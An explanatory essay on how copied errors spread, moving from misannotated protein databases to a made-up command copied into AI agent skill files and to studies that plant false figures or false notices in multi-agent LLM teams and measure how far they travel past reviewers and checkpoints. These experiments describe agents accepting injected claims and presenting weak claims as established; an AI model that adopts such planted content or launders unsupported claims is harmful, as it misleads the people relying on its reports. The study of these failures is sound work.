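A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists can read their order, or sequence, from an organism's genes. Reading sequences is cheap, but finding out what a protein does takes laboratory work, so hardly any proteins have been tested. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) reported that TrEMBL, a large public protein database, had nearly 185 million entries and that experts had reviewed only 0.3% of that number by hand.

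Software labels most of the rest. It compares a new sequence with those already in the databases, finds a close match and copies that protein's label. This often works, because proteins with similar sequences tend to do similar jobs. But evolution regularly duplicates a gene and turns one of the copies to a new purpose. As de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, explain, a difference of a few amino acids can change which reaction an enzyme carries out. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.)

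Errors become more likely when software copies a label that was itself copied. Suppose a laboratory has tested protein A. Protein B matches A at 70% of its positions, so software gives it A's label. Protein C matches B equally well and gets B's label, and so on. If the differences fall at random, the fourth protein to receive the copied label matches A at only about 24% of positions (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). Rembeza and Engqvist consider anything under 25% well below the level at which one can safely assume the same function. No single step looks reckless, but the program that labels the fourth protein never compares it with A.

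### Error rates in four databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often such labels were wrong. The study examined 7,255 database entries labelled as members of 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied closely. An entry counted as mislabelled if its sequence did not fit the family's known pattern or lacked a part that the reaction requires.

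Three of the databases, GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, got most of their labels from software. Their average error rates ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes. Curators at the fourth, Swiss-Prot, check entries by hand, and its error rate was at or near zero in four of the six groups. But among the terpene cyclases, 4% of Swiss-Prot's labels were wrong, no better than KEGG's 3%. Swiss-Prot also listed a soybean protein under the wrong name, even though a laboratory had already identified the protein correctly.

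Part of this large contrast may come from the choice of proteins. Swiss-Prot is weighted towards the proteins that scientists know best, which are also the easiest to label. The 37 families came from groups in which closely related enzymes carry out different reactions, so they were harder than average for software to label. The figure of 63% should not be applied to proteins in general.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. The software could identify roughly what kind of enzyme a protein was, but the label named an exact reaction. In a related case, a reference collection called Pfam used "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" as the name for a part that many different enzymes share. Other databases copied the phrase onto individual proteins without mentioning Pfam. A reader would think it described one enzyme that performs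 both reactions, and no such enzyme exists in that group. The name was fine in Pfam, but the copied labels didn't show that it referred to a group.

The error rate in these families also rose, from almost zero among entries submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 to about 40% among those submitted in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues think copying was a major cause. They found a protein labelled "mandelate racemase" that almost certainly does something else, and 11 very similar sequences with the same label. They could not prove that the label had been copied between them, because the entries did not record where their labels came from.

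### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

Schnoes and colleagues had judged labels by computer, but Rembeza and Engqvist tested them in the laboratory for a single class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. The enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, and only 17 had experimental evidence. The researchers picked 122 sequences that covered the variety of the class, used bacteria to produce the proteins, and got 65 that they could test.

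All the known enzymes of this class share a certain structural part. Of the 65 proteins, 24 had it, and 14 of those worked as labelled. The other 41 lacked it, and the tests gave no good evidence that any of them belonged in the class. Several carried out one of four other reactions. Since 78% of all the sequences in the class lacked the part, Rembeza and Engqvist estimated that at least 78% of the labels were wrong.

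That figure is extrapolated from a sample to a whole class. A protein can also fail a laboratory test because it folded badly in the bacteria, so inactivity alone is weak evidence of a wrong label. The estimate is convincing mainly because the missing part and the four other reactions support the same conclusion. A newer labelling program, described in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, provides some further support, since it did not assign the expected label to 86% of the same sequences. But its output is also a computer prediction, and the labels it assigned instead may be wrong too.

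Between the 2017 and 2019 versions of BRENDA, the class nearly tripled in size, while the number of entries with the right structural part fell by 11. So all of the growth came from proteins that probably did not belong there, and the estimated share of wrong labels rose to 87%.

Rembeza and Engqvist offer two speculative explanations for the mislabelling. The original error may have been human. Scientists who first described one of the enzymes now in the class mistook it for an oxidase, and Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that software then gave similar proteins the same label. Another error may have occurred when the official naming system merged an older class into this one, along with an enzyme that belonged in neither.

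Recent work on bacteria suggests that automatic protein labels still need a lot of correction. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) examined ten bacterial genomes that experts had reviewed by hand after software had labelled them. The experts renamed about a quarter of the proteins. Roughly half of those changes were stylistic, and the rest, about 13% of all proteins, altered what the entry said about the protein's function. Some of these replaced "hypothetical protein" with an actual function, so not all of them corrected an error. Caspi and colleagues, who run BioCyc, counted changes but did not measure how much more accurate the labels had become. They cite an earlier study that put curators' own error rate at about 1.5%.

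An expert needs between two weeks and three months to curate one genome, and there are more than 100,000 bacterial genomes. Even at two weeks each, a single curator would need nearly 4,000 years.

### Why agreement among copies proves little

People often check a doubtful fact by looking for it in a second source. For the enolases, one of the six protein groups that Schnoes and colleagues studied, the error rates in the three automatic databases were 24%, 22% and 22%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong about the same protein only about 1% of the time, and a label found in all three would have been very reliable. But many of their entries were identical, including the labels. If the databases simply share their entries, all three are wrong together more than 20% of the time, and checking the second and third adds almost nothing to checking the first.

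In December 2025, a GitHub search for react-codeshift would have found more than 200 projects that used it, all of which traced back to one update. The number of projects could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that the tool existed.

Scientific papers don't always provide an independent check either. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a mistake in which databases listed an enzyme that releases urea as one that releases ammonia. The error passed between databases and papers in both directions, and one group published a detailed structure of the protein that identified it with the wrong reaction. According to *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, the original mistake dates from the 1990s and had effects for more than 20 years.

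A machine-learning model can appear to confirm a database's labels independently when it was trained on those same labels. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked a model's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins that supposedly had no known function. In 121 cases the prediction exactly matched the label in UniProt, the collection that includes TrEMBL and Swiss-Prot, but 87% of those labels had been in the version of UniProt that supplied the model's training data.

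### Why corrections do not catch up

The original React skill file no longer contains the mistake. *react-modernization* (2026), an audit by the security company Snyk of a copy in a public directory, shows that the file called the real jscodeshift by 16 February. Snyk's audit of the original on 7 March shows the same. Snyk still rated the file a medium risk, because the corrected commands download rewriting rules from the internet and run them. But another copy, HermeticOrmus's *react-modernization*, tells the agent to install jscodeshift and then run the invented react-codeshift. Its directory page lists the last update as eight months ago. The copy can't be older than the original file, which dates from October 2025, so the invented command must still have been available in June 2026 or later.

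Somebody once typed "Putaitve" for "Putative" in a protein database entry, and software copied the misspelling into other entries. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) use it to show how copied errors persist, since different people are unlikely to have made the same mistake in so many related records. Database staff had corrected many of the early entries, but the misspelling was still in 83 GenBank records and 46 in another database, RefSeq. This error is harmless and unusually easy to search for, but a wrong label made of correctly spelled words is much harder to find.

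Some time after their analysis, Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong entries in GenBank NR. Scientists had corrected three, and a fourth no longer had a label. The other 107 were unchanged, partly because GenBank is an archive in which each entry belongs to the scientists who submitted it. Only they can correct it, and they may have retired or moved on to other work.

A correction to an entry can reach its copies only if there is a record of where they are. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, found that UniProt entries widely reused whole sentences from one another, often with no indication of where a sentence came from. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the source of the label in 73% of them. About 9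 million of those pointed to a source that no longer existed or had been merged into another record. Some sources had been removed for harmless reasons, such as duplication, but even then nobody had updated the records that depended on them.

Knowing where a copy came from does not correct it. GitHub keeps a good history of where code comes from, which is how Eriksen could trace 237 projects to one update, but a fork stays the same until its owner fetches the newer version. Automatic updating would solve that, and some databases already do it for records derived directly from one another. But it would also spread every new mistake to all the copies just as quickly, as happened with the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare files. A compromise would be to notify the owner of each copy when its source changes and let them decide whether to update.

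Schnoes and colleagues recommend attaching a short code to every label to show what kind of evidence supports it. Software could then copy labels only from proteins that a laboratory has tested, which would limit every chain of copying to one step. Many proteins would have a vague label or none, and researchers who want a best guess might object. The codes also would not correct the wrong labels already in the databases.

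The react-codeshift error was simpler to fix. Every copy of the command, whether it used npx or bunx, sent its request to the same registry, so when Eriksen claimed the name there, all 237 projects became harmless at once, including those whose owners never heard about the problem. Protein labels can't all be fixed in one place like this, because someone who has copied a label into a spreadsheet can use it for years without consulting a database again.

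## A false figure passed through four AI agents writing a financial report

The invented name react-codeshift stayed the same as people copied it, so a text search could find the copies. But AI agents that produce a report together rewrite what they receive. One takes a number from a document, the next calculates with it, and a third turns the result into sentences, so a wrong number can reach the reader as a wrong explanation. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder such errors become to find as they pass from agent to agent, and tested whether checking at every handoff works better than checking at the end.

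The chain has four agents. The researcher extracts figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The analyst calculates ratios and year-to-year changes from those figures. The writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks whether the report contradicts itself. Each later agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so only the researcher can consult the filings. In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

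The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert answers. Ten of the questions produced no figures to alter. For each of the other 140, a program changed two or three numbers in the researcher's output before the analyst read it, which made 346 seed errors. The program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Since Singh and Pawar knew every seed error, they could look for each one in every later agent's output.

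### How a cost turns into an explanation

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount a company spends on making what it sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst compares this with the previous year and reports a rise of 8.3%. The writer then says Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and links the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no filing to check the text against, approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

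Anyone with the filing could check the researcher's figure at a glance, but to check the analyst's rate they would also need the previous year's cost and have to redo the division. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier cost was right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, and the writer explained an increase that did not occur.

The example also shows that an error can stay checkable for longer than the paper suggests. Singh and Pawar say that the process has "laundered" the false figure completely, but the writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion. Only a reviewer without the filing is helpless. The error would be much harder to find if the writer had dropped the amount and kept the headwinds. (The example may not be one of the 346, because it changes the true figure by only 12.8%, less than the program's minimum of 15%.)

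### What two detectors found after each agent

Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on every agent's output. The first was a model judge, GPT-4o, which was instructed to act as a financial auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no access to the right answers. The second was an ordinary program that compared the figures in the text with FinanceBench's answers, the supporting passages from the filings, and the researcher's output from before the alteration.

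| Output checked | Model judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' performance fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations, and fell further when the calculations became prose. The reviewer made little difference because it left most of the text unchanged. The decline therefore seems to depend more on how much an agent changes the form of a claim than on how many agents have handled it.

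The paper goes too far in calling the loss nearly irreversible. At least 30 of the 346 errors were detected at a later stage after both detectors had missed them at an earlier one. The number matcher also did slightly better on the reviewer's text than on the writer's.

Neither detector found 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final report. Singh and Pawar count all of these as surviving undetected, but some may no longer have been in the report. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report. The detection rates at every stage are calculated from all 346 errors, apparently including any that the writer left out. A missing figure is harmless if nothing else depended on it, but the 8.3% can still mislead the reader if it remains. The paper doesn't separate the two cases, so the table probably overstates how much harder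 the remaining errors were to find.

A better judge catches more errors, but still misses some. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's altered output to four other models, the share of errors found ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. False percentages were easier to spot than false dollar amounts, which even the best model found only 86% of the time. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks odd, whereas a large company could plausibly have spent either $63 billion or $71 billion. The paper doesn't report false alarm rates for these models, so some of the higher scores may come from flagging more figures overall, including correct ones.

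### Keeping the source within reach

Singh and Pawar attribute the poor results of late checks to rewriting, which they say destroys the information needed to verify the original claim. The text that the agents pass on does lose this information, but the filing still exists, and a system can easily save each agent's output.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses such saved outputs to trace an error backwards. It splits the final text into claims and compares each claim with the texts that went directly into the final text, then with the texts behind those, and so on back to the original documents. If an intermediate summary supports a claim but the documents behind that summary do not, the error probably entered when a model wrote the summary. For Boeing, the trail would lead from the headwinds to the 8.3%, then to the $71.2 billion, and then to a filing that gives a different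 number. Comparing the report directly with the filing might also reveal the error, but it would not show which agent to fix.

Another approach is to send the source along with the claim. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, each of which summarised the text for the next. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted the claims. When the agents passed on only text, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning in chains that used one model throughout, and 31.3% did in a chain of five different models. When each claim travelled in a structured record with its source, evidence, history and a note on whether anything supported it, the shares rose to 97.0% and 95.7%.

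These were small open models, and part of the gain may come from giving each claim its own field, which makes it easy to copy. The records also don't correct false claims. A false figure of $71.2 billion would reach the reviewer unchanged, but it would come with a reference to the filing that the reviewer could check.

Judgments about a claim can get lost in the same way as its source. In one test in *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), GPT-4o read sets of web pages that all repeated a claim from a single weak source. When asked directly, it recognised the weakness in 97 of 100 cases. It then wrote a briefing for the next step, which had no access to the pages, and 76 of the 100 resulting answers presented the claim as established. When the briefing carried GPT-4o's own verdict as a separate label, only 3 answers did. The label has to be right, though, because in other runs the answering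 models also followed wrong labels, calling the claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

### An end check that could not change the report

For their main comparison, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and ran three versions of it. One had no checks, another had a number matcher after the reviewer, and the third used the same matcher as a checkpoint after each of the first three agents. When a checkpoint found a wrong figure, it added a note with the correction for the next agent.

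| | No check | End check | Checkpoint at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of seed errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. But the comparison is uneven, because the end check could detect errors but not correct the report or send it back, so it could not have reduced the number of surviving errors. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance variation between two runs of the same chain. The experiment shows that checking for errors works much better when the system also corrects them.

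An end check that could correct errors might have done nearly as well as the checkpoints. In the first experiment, the number matcher still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text. If an end check had removed that share of the surviving errors, about 19% would have remained, compared with 16.2% with checkpoints. This is a rough estimate, since it combines rates from two different chains and assumes that every error found gets fixed.

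Early correction does have an advantage that these figures don't measure. If a checkpoint replaces the $71.2 billion before the analyst reads it, nobody calculates the 8.3% or writes about headwinds. If an end check replaces it, the 8.3% and the explanation remain, and someone has to rewrite the passage. The survival rate seems to count only whether the false figure is still in the text, so a report could pass with a false explanation intact.

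Repair was also incomplete at the checkpoints. They flagged 266 of the 346 errors, and only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm. But in 87 cases the next agent removed the false figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the agent's input instead of relying on it to follow a note. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, also found that detecting an error didn't always lead to its repair. When a program pointed out faults in a model's reasoning as the model worked, 21% to 51% of the originally wrong answers came out right.

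Singh and Pawar blame such gaps for the drop in the quality score from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with checkpoints. The score measured whether a report was internally consistent, and the evaluator did not know the right figures. A fluent report about the wrong costs could therefore score higher than an accurate one that was missing a number.

The fall in scores may also be smaller than it looks. The end check did not change the reports, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than those from the chain with no check. Unless the evaluator also saw the end check's findings, that difference must be due to chance. Reports from the chain with checkpoints scored only 0.23 points lower than those from the unchecked chain, which is a smaller difference.

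### Why the escape rates cannot be multiplied

The first checkpoint flagged 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar subtract each from 100% to get "escape probabilities" of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and multiply these to predict how many errors get past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

Like p^n, this formula assumes independence, which means the second checkpoint would have to be as good at finding errors the first one missed as it is at finding errors in general. It was far worse at finding the missed ones. The three checkpoints together flagged 76.9% of the errors, hardly more than the first alone. All three missed the other 23.1%, more than twice the predicted share. Of the 85 errors the first checkpoint missed, the other two caught 5, compared with the roughly 48 the formula predicted.

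This is not surprising, because all three checkpoints used the same tool. If it cannot match "71200" with "$71.2B" after the researcher, it will probably fail again after the analyst. (Different checkers can share blind spots too, though usually not so completely.)

Singh and Pawar compare their 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived, and attribute the difference to problems with number formats. But escaping the checkpoints is not the same as surviving to the end, because an error that a checkpoint flags can still survive if the next agent ignores the correction, and one that escapes every checkpoint can still disappear if the writer doesn't use the figure.

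The escape rate of 89.3% at the third checkpoint has a further problem. By then, most of the false figures were no longer in the text:

| Checkpoint after | False figures still present | Flagged | Flagged as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the last column assumes that the checkpoints flagged only false figures that were still present. On that assumption, the third checkpoint found nearly half of the remaining errors. The 89.3% consists mostly of errors that had already disappeared, so it cannot support the paper's claim that nearly 90% are unrecoverable by the time a final check runs. That claim also conflicts with the matcher's 67.1% in the first experiment. The paper's forecast that 8% to 12% of errors would survive a chain of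 six agents with checkpoints is based on the same multiplication.

The second and third checkpoints may still have helped. An earlier checkpoint had already flagged at least 32 of the 37 errors that the third flagged, but an agent had kept the false figure anyway, and a later checkpoint can repeat the correction. The number of false figures fell from 243 in the analyst's output to 85 in the writer's, a much steeper drop than in the chain without checks, and the second checkpoint may have caused much of it. Testing a chain with only the first checkpoint would have settled the matter, but Singh and Pawar did not do this. Their advice to prioritize the first handoff is reasonable for errors that begin with the researcher, but deciding where to place checks in general requires evidence from other kinds of chain.

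### Errors that nobody planted

Every seed error in the experiment entered immediately after the researcher, which gave the first checkpoint the best chance of catching it. That checkpoint could not catch an analyst's division error, because it comes before the analyst's calculations. A number matcher would also have trouble with the supply chain disruptions in the Boeing example, since they contain no number. The matcher in the first experiment had something close to an answer key, and a company that already had the right figures in that form would have little need for a researcher to extract them.

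Errors that current models make on their own look different. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about company filings. Each model worked through four steps: finding passages, extracting figures, calculating and writing a short report. The models rarely miscopied a number or got the arithmetic wrong, and 95% to 99% of the claims that could be scored passed a check for those errors. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had a number that passed this one but wasn't what the model claimed it was. It might belong to another company, period or unit, or come from a calculation with the wrong inputs.

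One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. A checkpoint that only checks whether the number appears in the filing would accept 256. Comparing the answer with the correct one would catch most such errors, but outside a test nobody has the correct answer yet. A useful checkpoint would therefore also have to confirm which company, period and unit a number belongs to.

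The models in Singh and Pawar's chain are also old, and newer models behave very differently on some tasks. When Jiao and colleagues had models answer from pages that all relied on one weak source, GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. A current model reviewing the report might well ask where the $71.2 billion came from, but it could not tell that the figure was wrong without seeing the filing.

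### A chain in which errors became fewer

A second study, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, with no planted errors. It split each answer into claims and scored how far reference facts and a model judge supported them, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, which seems at first to contradict the snowball.

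Unlike the reviewer in the financial chain, each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so a later agent could go back to a version from before an error. The agents could also draw on what they had learned in training. Most models know something about photosynthesis, but few would know a particular company's costs well enough to correct them from memory.

Part of the improvement comes from the order of the models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third, so the average for the third position is Llama's average. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Even the latter scores are better than the 0.42 GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so the later agents probably corrected something.

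When individual claims passed from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. It deleted or "overcorrected" most of the rest. Overcorrecting means distorting or removing something true. Accuracy fell slightly over the three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as the score for unsupported claims improved, which can happen when an answer says less.

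The two studies found opposite trends, but they measured different things. One measured how easily a detector could find known errors, and the other measured how much of an answer lacked support. In both studies, many errors disappeared without any formal check, but a substantial share got through. Both also showed that removing errors can remove useful content, such as a cost figure that no agent replaced or a true statement about the Roman Empire. In neither study did the score for the finished text reliably reflect its accuracy. The financial reports with the most false figures scored higher for quality than the corrected ones, and the answers with the fewest unsupported claims were slightly less accurate than the first drafts.

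Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would allow a closer comparison, but they report no separate results for those runs.

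## A false notice given to one agent in a team: how the network's shape affects spread

The four agents in the financial chain worked in a line, so an error could only travel towards the report. In other teams, one agent hands out the work and collects the results, or every agent can read everything. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a false notice to one agent in a team and counted how many of the others accepted it.

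The notice, about moving a data source, was plausible but out of date. The teams ran on six toolkits for building groups of agents, two for each of three network shapes. In a chain, roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer work one after another. In a star, a hub gives instructions to three workers, who communicate only with the hub. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation. An agent counted as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if the output rejected it.

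| Toolkit | Shape | Agents | Agents that adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The network's shape mostly affected how fast the false notice spread. In the chains it moved one agent at a time, in the stars it went straight to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within three messages. Reviewers in the teams didn't reliably stop it.

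### An instruction spreads further than a message

The agent had little reason to doubt the notice, because Xie and colleagues put it in the agent's system-level instructions, where a developer tells an agent what its job is. Developers train models to follow these instructions, so an agent that passes on a notice from them is working as intended. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after one agent has accepted an error as an instruction, but not how often an agent would accept one.

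A later experiment in the same paper had a very different outcome. This time the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it appeared in the team's final result. They ran each toolkit 60 times on each of three kinds of task: data analysis, mathematics and science questions. In most of the 18 combinations of toolkit and task, the claim hardly ever reached the final result. The rate exceeded 12% only for MetaGPT on mathematics, where it was 46.7%.

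One experiment measured the share of agents and the other measured the share of final results, so the position of the false claim may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is very large. The paper calls the cascade "a structural consequence" of how the agents are connected, but the teams had the same shapes in both experiments.

Wording also affected how far the claim spread. With more persuasive messages, it reached at least 76.7% of results in every combination outside CrewAI. A team's shape is not enough to predict what it will do with a false claim, since CrewAI and LangGraph are both stars, but the claim reached between 31.7% and 51.7% of results in CrewAI and at least 98.3% in LangGraph.

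### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with equations like those for epidemics. For each agent i, the model tracks s_i, the probability that the agent currently holds the error. It needs three other quantities:

- A is the wiring matrix, a table of zeros and ones. The entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j.
- β (beta) is the adoption probability per link, the chance that an agent takes up the error in one round from one upstream agent that holds it.
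- δ (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round.

The probability for the next round is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β × a_ij × s_j(t))].

The first part covers an agent that already holds the error and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet but picks it up from at least one upstream agent. Π_j multiplies the terms for all the upstream agents, which gives the chance that none of them passes the error on.

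Suppose three agents all read one another, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, and only the first holds the error. After one round, the first agent still holds it with probability 0.8, and each of the others, having had one exposure, holds it with probability 0.5. The average probability of holding the error across the team has risen from 33% to 60%.

In the second round, the chance that the second agent already holds the error and keeps it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it doesn't hold the error, it can pick it up from the first agent (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) or the third (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The chance of getting it from at least one of them is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. This applies only to the half of cases in which the agent didn't already hold the error, so it adds 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, for a total of 0.675. The third agent has the same probability and the first has 0.7275, so the average is now 69%.

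While few agents hold an error, the model predicts that it will grow if

β × ρ(A) > δ.

ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the wiring matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the factor by which the wiring multiplies an error each round when the error keeps circulating. In the example, each agent has two readers, so ρ(A) = 2 and β × ρ(A) = 1, well above δ = 0.2. If the agents accepted errors less readily and β were 0.08, the product would be 0.16, which is less than δ, and the average would fall from 33% to 32% and then 30%.

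For a star with four workers, ρ(A) is also 2. The hub passes its error to four workers in one round, and all four report back to the hub in the next, so the wiring multiplies the error by four over two rounds, equivalent to two per round. In a mesh of five agents, the other four read each agent's output, so ρ(A) = 4.

### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

In a chain of three agents, the second reads the first and the third reads the second. Multiplying by A moves the error one place along the chain, and the third multiplication moves it off the end. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) = 0. Under the condition, an error therefore cannot grow, however readily the agents adopt it. But if β = 1, the error still reaches the last agent every time.

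The paper's data show the same problem. To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues had teams of five agents pass on a meaningless codeword for five rounds, with 20 runs for each shape. According to the appendix, each agent in the chain could read only the agent before it. The fitted values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and the codeword reached 92% of the agents. Taken at face value, a β of 0.92 means that an error gets through all four handoffs at the first attempt 72% of the time (0.92^4 ≈ 0.72).

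The chains in the main experiment had more links, but none led backwards. Later agents in LangChain read everything written before them, and those in MetaGPT read several earlier documents. These extra links give an error more ways to move forward, but ρ(A) stays at zero because there is still no loop. The notice reached 89% of the agents in LangChain and 100% in MetaGPT.

The condition describes what happens to an error in the long run. In a one-way chain, the model predicts that the error will die out, since the first agent will eventually drop it and no other agent can pass it back, but the team will have finished its work by then. When each agent acts only once, the p^n formula for long chains is a better guide, with β in place of p and the number of handoffs in place of n.

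The condition can also predict growth when a claim spreads little. When the researchers added a checking layer to two of the teams, the fitted δ was zero, so the condition predicted growth for any β, but the planted claim reached only 4% to 18% of the agents. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio β × ρ(A) / δ as "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor", which seems right.

The fitted β of 0.92 may differ from the actual rate at which one agent passes an error to the next, because the fitting procedure starts every agent at the average share observed in the first round instead of starting with one agent that holds the codeword. The first agent in a one-way chain reads nobody, so its probability in the model can never rise above that average, even though it had the codeword from the beginning.

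### Errors that start at the hub and errors that start with a worker

In the two star toolkits, Xie and colleagues also gave the notice to either the hub or a worker. When the hub received it, all the agents adopted it. When a worker received it, the adoption rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The paper attributes this gap to the hub's central position in the network, but the model predicts a much smaller one. In a star with three workers, the model gives an error that starts at the hub an early advantage of √3, or about 1.7, over one that starts with a worker. The observed ratios were about 10 and 6. The model also predicts that a worker's error will eventually reach every agent if agents rarely recover.

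A likely reason is that the model uses the same β for both directions of a link. Workers receive the hub's messages as instructions, while the hub receives theirs as reports, which it can shorten, ignore or overrule. An error can therefore pass easily from the hub to a worker, but rarely from a worker to the hub.

The low rates may also reflect runs in which the error never started, so the hub had nothing to block. One agent in a team of four is 25% of the team. If the 9.7% and 15.9% are average shares of the agents, as the paper's other adoption rates are, then in many runs even the worker with the notice did not adopt it. The hub in LangGraph decides which worker acts next and may never have called on that one, or the worker's task may have had nothing to do with the data source.

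### How a coordinator can "amplify" errors and still reduce them

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools and computing budget. Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The independent teams had three agents that worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the coordinated teams, a fourth agent assigned the work and reviewed the results.

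The figure of 17.2 can't refer to failed tasks. Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed at everything would fail less than twice as often. A revised version of the paper from 2026 makes clear that it contains several measures of error:

| Compared with a single agent | Independent agents | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 1.18 times as many | 1.01 times as many |
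| Factual errors | 4.6% more | 22.7% fewer |
| "Trace-level" amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |

The first row is calculated from the success rates in the paper, which gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The 22.7% average also includes teams whose agents debated one another and teams that combined debate with a coordinator. The last row is an estimate of how much extra computation the team's coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working. By these definitions, a coordinated team can have an amplification of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than a single agent, because the extra work may include finding and correcting mistakes.

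The 17.2 is harder to interpret. Independent agents don't exchange messages, and the paper reports no coordination failures for them, yet they have the highest score for the work that such failures cause. They also needed fewer turns than the coordinated teams, averaging 11.4 compared with 27.7. In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues found that higher amplification went with worse performance on tasks with many tools. This link was no longer statistically significant after they added two more sets of tasks (the p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.332). The factual errors are better evidence that a coordinator catches mistakes.

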